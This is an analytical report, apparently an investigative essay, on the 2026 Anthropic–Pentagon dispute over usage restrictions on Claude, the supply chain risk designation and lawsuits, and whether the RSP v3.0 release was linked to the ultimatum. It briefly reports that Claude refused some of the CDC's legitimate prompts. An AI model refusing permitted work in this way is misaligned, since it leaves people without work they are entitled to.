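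Michael's explanation of the dispute over weapons is hard to reconcile with Parnell's. In an interview published by The Republic, Michael said he had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle. The military wanted to give more autonomy to swarms of drones, underwater vehicles and other machines, partly to keep up with China. He traced the dispute to a debate over Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense program, which would put weapons in space. He was talking partly about future systems, so Parnell may have been right about what the Pentagon wanted in February. But the restriction on autonomous weapons clearly stood in the way of something Michael hoped to do later.

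The Pentagon's remaining argument was that Anthropic's competitors had not made the same objection. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that Google, Meta and xAI were willing to accept the policy on lawful uses, and that this limited Anthropic's bargaining power. Anthropic had more bargaining power in classified work, where Claude was the only model in use. xAI had recently signed an agreement to bring Grok into classified systems, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating.

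### When the meeting was set

Anthropic knew at least eight days before the ultimatum that a serious threat was coming. On February 16, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official saying Hegseth was "close" to ending business with the company and designating it a supply chain risk. The official promised to "make sure they pay a price". Anthropic said no government official had raised a supply chain concern with it before this threat.

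News of the meeting came out on Monday, February 23, when Axios' *Hegseth to meet Anthropic CEO as Pentagon threatens banishment* (2026) reported that Hegseth had "summoned" Amodei for Tuesday morning. One defense official said Hegseth would effectively be giving him an ultimatum, and another said "this is not a friendly meeting". Anthropic's spokesperson described the talks as productive and in good faith. AFP's *Anthropic at loggerheads with US military over AI use* (2026) credited Axios with the first report, and a US official confirmed the plan to AFP the same day. Bloomberg's confirmation is timestamped 11:38 a.m. Eastern.

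None of these reports gives the date on which Hegseth's office contacted Anthropic. It was Monday at the latest and may have been the week before. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, released with v3.0, dates part of its contents to Sunday, February 22. If the Pentagon called the meeting on Monday, Anthropic had probably written that part before it knew that Amodei would see Hegseth on Tuesday. If the invitation came earlier, Anthropic could have finished the package and chosen its release date with the meeting in mind. The invitation itself, or an entry in Amodei's calendar, would establish when Anthropic was contacted.

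### The meeting on February 24

At 7:52 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday, an Associated Press story by Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) described the meeting as still to come. Anthropic declined to comment. At 4:49 p.m., Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) covered the ultimatum, which Axios had reported first. The meeting took place between those times.

Hegseth brought five senior officials, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). They were Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, Michael, Parnell, acquisition chief Michael Duffy and general counsel Earl Matthews. Anthropic's delegation included Amodei and its head of policy, Sarah Heck.

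Heck's description is the best evidence of what happened, because the government did not dispute it in court. The two sides discussed Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous warfare. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe, insecure or open to tampering, which are the kinds of danger a supply chain risk designation is meant to address.

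People who spoke to reporters gave further details. Axios reported that Hegseth brought up the Maduro raid and the claim that Anthropic had complained to Palantir. Amodei denied that the company had raised any such concern. He repeated that Claude could automate missile defense but would not give up either restriction. One source called the meeting "cordial" and said nobody had raised their voice, while a senior defense official called it "not warm and fuzzy at all". Both descriptions fit Heck's account, in which Hegseth was complimentary for most of the meeting and made his threats at the end.

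He told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by Friday, February 27. The court put the deadline at 5:00 p.m., while press reports and *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) put it at 5:01. The extra minute, which made no practical difference, appears in a senior Pentagon official's statement to reporters after the meeting.

### The three threats

| Threat | What would happen to Anthropic | What would happen to the Pentagon's access to Claude |
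|---|---|---|
| End the contract | It would lose an agreement worth up to $200 million | The Pentagon would need a replacement, including for classified work |
| Supply chain risk designation | Hegseth said he would bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency | The Pentagon would lose Claude, and contractors would have to remove it from their military work |
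| Defense Production Act | The government would compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions | The Pentagon would keep Claude on its own terms |

The designation and the Defense Production Act are hard to reconcile, because the government would have to call Anthropic a danger to national security to designate it, but essential to national security to compel it to supply Claude. The Pentagon could in principle have banned Claude from its most sensitive systems and demanded it for everything else, but it depended on Claude most in its classified systems, so the ban would have cut off the access it most wanted to keep.

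Accounts differ on whether Hegseth meant to carry out both threats. Heck and Axios described invoking the Defense Production Act as an alternative to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. That would make sense as a bargaining tactic, since Hegseth would have to carry out only one threat. But after the meeting, a senior Pentagon official told reporters that Hegseth would do both if Anthropic refused, and Albergotti reported the same. Carrying out both threats would have meant forcing Anthropic to supply a product that the government was also banning as a security risk.

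The Pentagon probably made both threats because it depended on Claude. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defense official told Axios before the meeting. Ending the contract or designating the company would punish Anthropic but leave the Pentagon needing a replacement. Using the Defense Production Act would avoid that problem, but was legally uncertain. The government had used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the supply of vaccines and ventilators, but had rarely used it so openly against a company's wishes. One defense consultant thought Anthropic could argue in court that the act did not cover software custom-built for sensitive government work. Albergotti nevertheless expected the Pentagon to use the act and prevail, which would have allowed Anthropic to comply without appearing to give in.

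### No sign of the RSP in the talks

Neither the district court's statement of undisputed facts nor the factual account in Anthropic's complaint mentions the RSP, a pause in training or Anthropic's rules on catastrophic risk. The reports of the meeting by Axios, the Associated Press and Albergotti do not mention them either. On February 27 Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the talks had reached an impasse over "two exceptions", on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in the Pentagon's favor, also traces the dispute to contractual limits on the use of Claude.

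Some press coverage could suggest that the dispute was about Anthropic's safety policy. On the day the company loosened that policy, Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) said the threat was over Anthropic's "refusal to loosen its safety standards". The standards in question were the usage restrictions, not the safety policy. The Associated Press mentioned Amodei's warnings about AI's potentially catastrophic dangers, but only as background on the company.

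The Defense Production Act threat comes closest to the subject of the RSP. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". If he meant this literally, the government might have demanded a retrained Claude, or one without the protections against biological weapons that the RSP requires. In Heck's narrower, undisputed account, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This fits everything else the two sides had been arguing about.

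If the RSP had been a bargaining chip, one side would probably have mentioned it. Anthropic could have presented v3.0 as a sign of flexibility, and the Pentagon could have claimed it as a concession. The court quoted only short passages from some 46 pages of emails, so the rest may contain a passing reference to the RSP. These sources also cover what Anthropic and the Pentagon told each other, with almost nothing about what Amodei and his colleagues discussed among themselves as they prepared for the meeting and the release of v3.0.

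## The release of v3.0 and what reporters were told about a link, 24 to 27 February 2026

Anthropic told at least two news organizations that v3.0 was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon. Reporters found no evidence against this, but some suggested a connection because both stories broke on the same Tuesday. The timing looks more or less suspicious depending partly on which event came first, and the order is only partly clear from the published timestamps.

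### The order of events on February 24

At 7:52 a.m. Eastern, the Associated Press was still describing the meeting between Hegseth and Amodei as upcoming. Axios had reported the ultimatum by early afternoon, so the meeting had ended by then. A reader posted the text of the Axios story on an online forum with the timestamp 19:19, which is 2:19 p.m. in Washington if the forum uses Universal Time, as it appears to.

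According to Issuepedia, a wiki that catalogs news articles, TIME posted its exclusive on the dropped pledge at 3:00 p.m. Eastern. Anthropic's announcement and the essay Karnofsky published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), each have a date but no time.

| Time in Washington | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| After 7:52 a.m. and before 2:19 p.m. | Hegseth gives Amodei the ultimatum | Associated Press story from before the meeting; forum copy of the Axios story |
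| By 2:19 p.m. | Axios reports the ultimatum | Timestamp on the forum copy, if in Universal Time |
| 3:00 p.m. | TIME publishes its exclusive on v3.0 | Issuepedia's record |
| 4:49 p.m. | Bloomberg Law carries Bloomberg's report of the ultimatum | Timestamp on the story |
| Hour unknown | Anthropic announces v3.0 | Date only |
| Hour unknown, probably after the announcement | Karnofsky publishes his essay | Date only; he assumes readers know the announcement |

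Two other sources give times for the announcement, but neither is much help. Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*, summarized it for a blockchain news site at 20:48, with no time zone given. That would be 3:48 p.m. in Washington if the site used Universal Time, and 8:48 p.m. if it used Eastern time. *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* (2026), an anonymous compilation of news reports, puts the announcement at 9:06 a.m., which is almost certainly wrong. It places the announcement after the meeting and is marked as updated at 9:08 a.m., yet it includes details of the ultimatum that officials gave reporters only after the meeting. TIME would also have had little reason to call its article an exclusive six hours after Anthropic announced the news itself.

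TIME attributed the news to "company officials", which suggests that its article appeared before Anthropic's announcement or at about the same time. If so, Hegseth delivered the ultimatum first, Axios reported it, and v3.0 became public in mid-afternoon. This is the most likely order, but the timestamps do not rule out an announcement earlier in the day, even before the meeting.

Whichever came first, Anthropic had almost certainly planned the release before it received the ultimatum. By 3:00 p.m., TIME had interviewed Kaplan, read the new policy and got a reaction from Painter at METR. To do all this after the meeting, Anthropic would have had to offer TIME the story, arrange the interview and hand over the text within a few hours, while also preparing to publish v3.0. It is much more likely that the company had approached TIME at least a day earlier.

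Anthropic could still have planned the release with the Pentagon in mind. It had known for eight days that officials were threatening to punish it. It could also have postponed the release on Tuesday, although TIME already had the interview and the policy and might have published anyway.

Neither Anthropic's announcement of v3.0 nor TIME's report on it mentioned the Pentagon. The phrase "national security" appears twice in the announcement, once in a quotation from RAND about protecting model weights and once in a sentence on how to persuade the government to act on AI safety. Kaplan told TIME that the change was a pragmatic response to political and scientific realities, and denied that the company was giving in to market incentives. The political reality Anthropic described in its announcement was the lack of federal regulation.

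Karnofsky did not mention the Pentagon either. He explained why Anthropic made the change now, but did not consider waiting a few days for the dispute to pass. If he, TIME and Anthropic had finished writing before the meeting, that would explain why they left out the ultimatum. But the dispute had been in the news for more than a week, so they could have addressed it.

### Anthropic's denial

The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic dials back AI safety commitments* (Ramkumar and Wells, 2026), as reprinted in the Indian newspaper Mint, reported that Anthropic was softening its policy to keep up with other AI labs. It described the "battle with the Defense Department" as another problem for the company, not as a reason for the change.

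According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*, Anthropic also told the Journal that the change was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon. The anonymous compilation has what appears to be a fuller version of this statement, in which a spokeswoman said the new policy was meant to help Anthropic compete amid an "uneven policy backdrop" that left companies to make their own judgments about safeguards. The compiler listed the Journal among the sources but did not say which statement came from which outlet.

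An Anthropic spokesperson also told Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, that the change to the safety policy was unrelated to the Pentagon negotiations. DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026), first published on February 25, reports that the spokesperson confirmed the meeting had taken place and said the company had continued "good-faith conversations about our usage policy". That description of the talks supports the denial, because the usage policy is a separate document from the RSP. Anthropic had given Axios the same sentence about the usage policy on the day of the meeting.

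Anthropic had a reason to deny a link, since admitting one would have made the company look as if it had given way under pressure while claiming to stand firm. But a false denial would have been risky, because people in several departments had helped prepare v3.0 and its companion documents, and any of them could have contradicted it.

The denial may also not have covered the timing of the release. Gizmodo and DW both paraphrased it, so the exact wording is uncertain, but both reported that Anthropic denied a connection between the policy change and the negotiations. A company could truthfully say that about a policy it had been working on for a year and still have chosen the release date with the dispute in mind. Neither outlet reported asking how Anthropic had picked the date.

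Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, announced in early February that he was leaving Anthropic. According to the compilation, people familiar with the matter connected his departure at least partly to the company's decision to modify its safety policy. If they were right, some employees knew of the coming change about two weeks before the ultimatum. The evidence is thin, and the compilation does not identify the outlet that spoke to these people. Sharma's letter to colleagues, as quoted by Bloomberg, refers to "a whole series of interconnected crises", and he did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked him about the policy change.

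### CNN's two versions

In the first version of its story, CNN described the change as a response to competition and reported that it was "not clear" whether the change was related to the meeting with Hegseth. The Toronto news channel CP24 carried that version. An Anthropic spokesperson did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment.

Duffy and Eadicicco reported in the updated version of *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon discussions, "according to a source familiar with the matter". They also added a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who called the new policy the company's strongest yet on "public accountability and transparency". The part they quoted did not address the Pentagon.

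CNN replaced "not clear" with a denial from one unnamed person. It did not report whether that person worked for Anthropic. If they did, CNN may have received the same denial as the Journal and DW, and its report would not be separate confirmation.

CNN also kept a paragraph from the first version about the "increasing pressure and competition" that Anthropic faced from the government and its rivals, which cited Hegseth's plans to invoke the Defense Production Act and designate the company a supply chain risk. The updated story therefore included a statement that the two events were unrelated and, further down, listed the ultimatum among the pressures on a company that had just changed its policy.

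Both versions also contain a dating error. CNN correctly placed Anthropic's blog post and Hegseth's ultimatum on Tuesday, but further down it reported that the change came "a day after" the ultimatum. CNN may have written that sentence on Wednesday and counted from that day. Other news sites reprinted the story with the mistake.

The release of RSP 3.0 and the Pentagon ultimatum both took place on Tuesday, February 24. Anthropic's announcement is dated that day, the policy's cover reads "Effective February 24, 2026", and DW gave the same date for both events. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* put the announcement on Wednesday, February 25. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, may have been using local time, since 3:00 p.m. in Washington is 1:30 a.m. the next day in India.

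The mistake makes the new policy look more like an answer to Hegseth, because a one-day gap would have given Anthropic a night to consider his threats and make a concession. In fact it had a few hours at most, and if it posted the announcement before the meeting, it had not yet heard the ultimatum.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on emerging technologies, told CNN's Becky Anderson that the shift reflected Anthropic's confidence in its product and not military pressure, according to the summary in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Nothing in the summary indicates that he had inside information about the decision. His explanation also differs from Anthropic's, which stressed uncertainty about the risks from its models.

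### Coverage without a denial

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, Purnell wrote that the new policy "coincides with" the growing conflict over the military's use of Claude, but he did not suggest that the conflict had caused the change. He attributed the change mainly to commercial competition, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both hoping to go public as early as that year.

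Purnell quoted an Anthropic spokeswoman only on the company's need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". CNN's updated version includes the same sentence, so Anthropic was probably sending reporters a prepared statement. The parts that Bloomberg and CNN quoted did not address the Pentagon. The company seems to have denied a link only when reporters asked.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also attributed the change to competition. It noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Because Amodei had already made this argument publicly before v3.0 came out, Anthropic is less likely to have invented it that week to hide a concession to the Pentagon.

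Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* was more suspicious. It called the Pentagon's pressure campaign "the elephant in the room" and pointed out that neither TIME nor Anthropic had mentioned it. It also described Anthropic as choosing the day the Hegseth news broke to drop the pledge. This assumes that the company was free to pick the date that Tuesday, although TIME's interview and the accompanying documents show that preparations were well advanced. Engadget cited no source for a connection. It also suggested that Anthropic's ethics might be getting "grayer" as its valuation rose, which would explain the change without the Pentagon.

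Gizmodo reported the denial and doubted it, writing that "it's hard not to read the change in that light". It asked Anthropic for more information but got no comment before publication. Gizmodo conceded that Anthropic had possibly, "maybe even likely", always intended to loosen the policy, and that the change might have been due that week anyway. It argued mainly that a company in Anthropic's position would look as if it were compromising, whatever its reasons.

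Gizmodo presented Anthropic's willingness to let Claude help with missile defense as a second sign of compromise. Anthropic had reportedly been open to this exception since December, although it looked new because Semafor had published the story on Wednesday. The exception is therefore not evidence that the ultimatum changed anything, and it has no connection with the RSP.

### How the headlines blurred the two documents

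More than a week before v3.0 came out, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had already used the word "safeguards" for the two restrictions in the military dispute.

Enterprise AI World ran the headline "Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense". The article described Hegseth's ultimatum as a demand to "roll back the company's AI safeguards", a phrase CNN had also used. This wording was confusing because a reader who did not know there were two documents would reasonably conclude that Hegseth had told Anthropic to roll something back and that Anthropic had done so.

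Purnell used "guardrails" for two different things in his article. He wrote that Anthropic had loosened its commitment to its guardrails, meaning the RSP, and later that it was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it insisted on guardrails, meaning its usage terms. Both statements are correct, but a reader who misses the distinction could think Anthropic was giving up and defending the same thing in the same week.

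Other headlines treated the two subjects as separate but connected them by timing. CNN put the change "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". Engadget put it "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", which comes closer to implying that the pressure caused it. NDTV's headline linked the dropped pledge to the "deadline threat", although its article attributed the change to competition.

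The anonymous compilation took the confusion furthest. It described the two restrictions as "rooted in" the RSP, which has no rule on either subject, and called the release of v3.0 "The Capitulation". It concluded from this that the Pentagon no longer needed to carry out its threats. But the restrictions were still in place, and two days later Amodei refused to drop them.

### The basis for each statement

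| Kind of statement | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Denial in Anthropic's name | A spokesperson, to DW; the company, to The Wall Street Journal, as Gizmodo relayed it | The company's word |
| Denial by an unnamed source | One "source familiar with the matter", to CNN | Not given |
| Outside opinion against a link | Horowitz, on CNN | His own judgment |
| Inference from timing | Engadget and Gizmodo | The two events fell on the same day |
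| Coincidence noted, no position on a link | Purnell for Bloomberg; CNN's first version | None needed |
| No comment when asked | Anthropic, to CNN at first and to Gizmodo | None |
| No mention of the Pentagon | TIME; Anthropic's announcement; Karnofsky's essay | None |

None of these outlets reported direct evidence of a link, such as an internal document, a message between Anthropic and the Pentagon about v3.0, or a quote from anyone, even anonymous, who claimed to know that the dispute had affected the policy's text or release date. The denials are stronger evidence than the suspicions, because Anthropic knew why it had acted and the writers at Engadget and Gizmodo were guessing from the timing. But none of the reports quoted Amodei, Kaplan or Karnofsky on the question, and no documents accompanied the spokesperson's denial.

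CNN, Bloomberg, DW, Engadget and Gizmodo also quoted no official on whether Hegseth's team knew v3.0 was coming or regarded it as a concession. On Thursday, Michael publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex" and accused him of wanting to control the US military, but he did not mention the RSP in the remarks that DW quoted.

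## What happened after the deadline, and what it adds, February to December 2026

Amodei rejected Hegseth's demand on February 26, a day before the deadline. In a public statement, which Anthropic later quoted in its complaint, he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the request. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeated his offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

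Version 3.0 of the RSP had been in force for two days. Anthropic now had more freedom over which models it could train and release, but it had not changed its position on the two restrictions.

### The President's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to impose that ban on contractors.

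Both posts, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced in its August ruling, were about Anthropic's contract terms. Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that it wanted "veto power" over military operations. Neither man mentioned the RSP or that Anthropic had loosened a safety commitment three days earlier. By itself, that omission is weak evidence against a link, because even if Hegseth had regarded v3.0 as a concession, mentioning it would have undercut his portrayal of Anthropic as an arrogant company that refused to compromise.

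Hegseth came closest to the subject of the RSP when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic had just relaxed its policy on those risks, but Hegseth gave it no credit for doing so.

### Talks after the designation

Michael and Amodei kept negotiating by email. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". He added that he was running out of time. Hegseth's letter announcing the designation reached Anthropic at 8:48 that evening.

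Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that the government had been following two separate courses, with Michael trying to reach a deal in private while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public. Michael's email of March 4 gives some idea of what was still in dispute. He attached updated contract language and hoped it would work. In the lines Lin quotes, he does not ask Anthropic for anything outside the contract, such as a change to how it trains or tests its models.

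The two sides never reached that deal. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). He expected to move the rest by the end of that month. RSP v3.0 did not help save the relationship, if anyone at Anthropic had hoped it would.

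### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two statutes. In San Francisco, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. It also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the measures before her while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She cited, among other evidence, the hostile language of the two posts, their timing one day after Amodei's statement, and the fact that the Pentagon had raised no supply chain concern until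 the dispute was in the news. She read section 3252 as applying to covert sabotage, not to a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, but rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On April 8 it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*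 (2026). He considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be Hegseth's responsibility, and found that Hegseth had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In Constantin's summary, she argued that the statute covers suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and that Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

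On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

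The judges disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, but much less about what prompted it to act, and neither explanation they gave depends on the RSP. In its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit traced the "impetus" for the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. Lin put more weight on Anthropic's public statements about its refusal.

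In the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Lin read this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If she is right, a change to the RSP would have achieved even less. But the lawyers were defending a decision after the fact, and Anthropic had to decide based on what Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, which was that the company could avoid punishment by agreeing to "all lawful uses".

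### The RSP in the court records

Lin never mentions the RSP in her 59-page order. When she describes how Anthropic controls the risks of its commercial models, she lists training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy.

Anthropic took a similar approach in its own filings. The section of its complaint on the company's "foundational commitment to AI safety" covers its founding by former OpenAI employees, its status as a public benefit corporation, and the usage policy, but not the RSP. In its appeal brief, Anthropic again cited the usage policy as its example of how it manages Claude's risks.

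Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to leave the RSP out. The two restrictions were in the usage policy, so the lawyers did not need the RSP to explain the case. Mentioning it would also have been awkward, because Anthropic was telling the courts that the government had punished it for its safety principles, and it had dropped its best-known safety pledge 13 days before it sued. The same reasons applied whether or not the dispute had influenced v3.0, so the filings are almost no help in deciding whether it did.

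The government's papers are more informative, because its lawyers had something to gain from the RSP. In his memorandum, Michael gave four reasons for thinking that the risk from Anthropic had grown:

- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had supposedly asked for a role in approving operations.
- It used the press to put pressure on the Pentagon during the talks.
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

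He also warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology" if it felt that the Pentagon had crossed a red line.

Version 2.2 of the RSP would have supported that warning. In it, Anthropic promised to replace a deployed model with a weaker one if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Michael could have presented this as written proof that the company would withdraw a model on its own judgment, but Lin quotes no such argument from Michael's memorandum. The RSP probably did not occur to him. He completed the memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Lin found that it rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works. Michael may instead have thought v2.2 was no longer relevant, since Anthropic had replaced it six days before he completed the memorandum.

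Version 3.0 could also have helped the government. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". The government could have replied that the company had just given up another commitment because its competitors would not make the same one. In Lin's account of the arguments, it did not. Its lawyers may have considered the RSP irrelevant. If v3.0 had been a concession to the government, they would also have had a reason to avoid the subject, because raising it would have made Anthropic look cooperative.

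The government's record shows what it was willing to argue, but a missing reference there is weak evidence of what officials said to one another in February. Officials collected plenty of material on Anthropic's views about AI, including Amodei's January essay and his New York Times interview, which take up 137 of the roughly 255 pages that concern the Pentagon. But almost every document supporting the designation dates from March 2 or 3, or comes from the lawsuit itself. Lin concluded that officials had probably assembled their reasons afterward to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced.

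The agency's record is even weaker evidence about Anthropic's own decisions. Such a record normally contains the material the agency considered, so nobody would expect it to include drafts of v3.0, minutes of Anthropic's board or messages about the release date. The lawsuits were about the government's motives, so neither side had much reason to ask why Anthropic changed its safety policy.

Besides the emails that Lin did not quote, one other document in the record could still mention the RSP, a "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" on Anthropic, dated February 26, that an outside vendor prepared for the Pentagon. V3.0 had been in the news for two days by then, so a mention would not be surprising and would show only that the vendor knew about the change.

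### Where the RSP and the government's complaints may overlap

One incident in the government's case may involve safeguards that the RSP required. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this as a reason for distrust. It also came up in the negotiations, where Michael was assured in one of the emails that the problem was "now almost resolved".

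Lin does not identify what caused the refusals. The ASL-3 classifiers could plausibly have caused them, because an agency that studies dangerous diseases might well ask questions that resemble the content the classifiers are designed to detect. Claude's ordinary training could also have caused them.

If the classifiers were responsible, the RSP had already caused some friction with the government before the ultimatum. But v3.0 would have been a poor remedy, because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and the pledge it dropped had nothing to do with which questions Claude would answer for the CDC. Anthropic instead worked with its partners and the CDC to give the agency suitable access.

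A clearer conflict arose in June, when a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI model the military depends on unless the government approves first. Constantin describes the memo as a further step in the dispute with Anthropic. RSP v2.2 might have required Anthropic to replace such a model with a weaker one, which the memo would have barred without permission. By then, v3.0 had removed the general rule that could have required the replacement.

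This would matter more if the Pentagon had made a similar demand before February 24. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon never raised a concern during the negotiations about the company taking technical steps to disrupt the military. This is Anthropic's own account, but it fits Lin's finding that the supply chain concern appeared late. The June memo therefore suggests why the old RSP might have caused trouble later, but it probably doesn't explain why Anthropic changed it in February.

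### The RSP after v3.0

Anthropic revised the RSP three times by the end of May and did not restore the pause pledge. In its update log, Anthropic describes version 3.1 (April 2) as a minor clarification. The new wording states explicitly that the company may still pause voluntarily. Anthropic says this was already true of version 3.0, and the revision created no new obligation.

Version 3.1 also clarified the ambiguous threshold for automated research. Anthropic explained that AI reaches it by doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers' productivity would probably double first, because progress also depends on computing power, so the stricter rules would probably have applied sooner under the reading that Anthropic ruled out.

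Version 3.2, of April 29, strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic judges its own work. Version 3.3, of May 26, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between regular reports. The log entries for the three revisions do not mention the Pentagon, surveillance or military use.

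By the time of the first revision, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon and won its injunction. If it had dropped the pledge mainly to appease Hegseth, that reason had largely disappeared, and it could have brought the pledge back. It did not, which fits its claim that it had come to see the old policy as badly designed. But this is only modest evidence against a link. Restoring the pledge after five weeks would have been embarrassing, and Anthropic's competitors were still not bound by a similar pledge. Anthropic also still wanted to work with the government. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work.

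On April 2, 37 days after publishing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic also reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals. It had started its planned research projects on unconventional forms of security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Work on both was probably under way before February 24, which supports the view that the Roadmap came out of existing work and that Anthropic did not rush it out to soften the news about the pledge.

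### What the people involved said later

Amodei wrote to Anthropic's employees on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties. The Information, a technology news site, obtained the memo and reported on it the following week. In Lin's summary, he told them that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines "with integrity". He also dismissed the protections in OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon as "safety theater".

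Amodei wrote this document only three days after v3.0 came out, and it was more candid than a press statement. The closest he came to discussing the RSP was mentioning AI regulation. Nothing in Lin's summary suggests that the RSP was part of the quarrel, or that Anthropic had changed it to improve relations. However, Amodei was writing to a large staff in the middle of a public fight, and he is unlikely to have told them about such a trade if there had been one.

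Kaplan, who had explained the end of the pledge to TIME, later gave the California court a declaration as Anthropic's chief science officer. Lin cites it on how Claude works, how Anthropic trains it, and why the company would not give up the two restrictions. Kaplan probably knew as much as anyone about both the RSP change and that refusal. But the case was about the refusal, and none of the passages Lin cites deals with why the RSP changed or how Anthropic chose the date.

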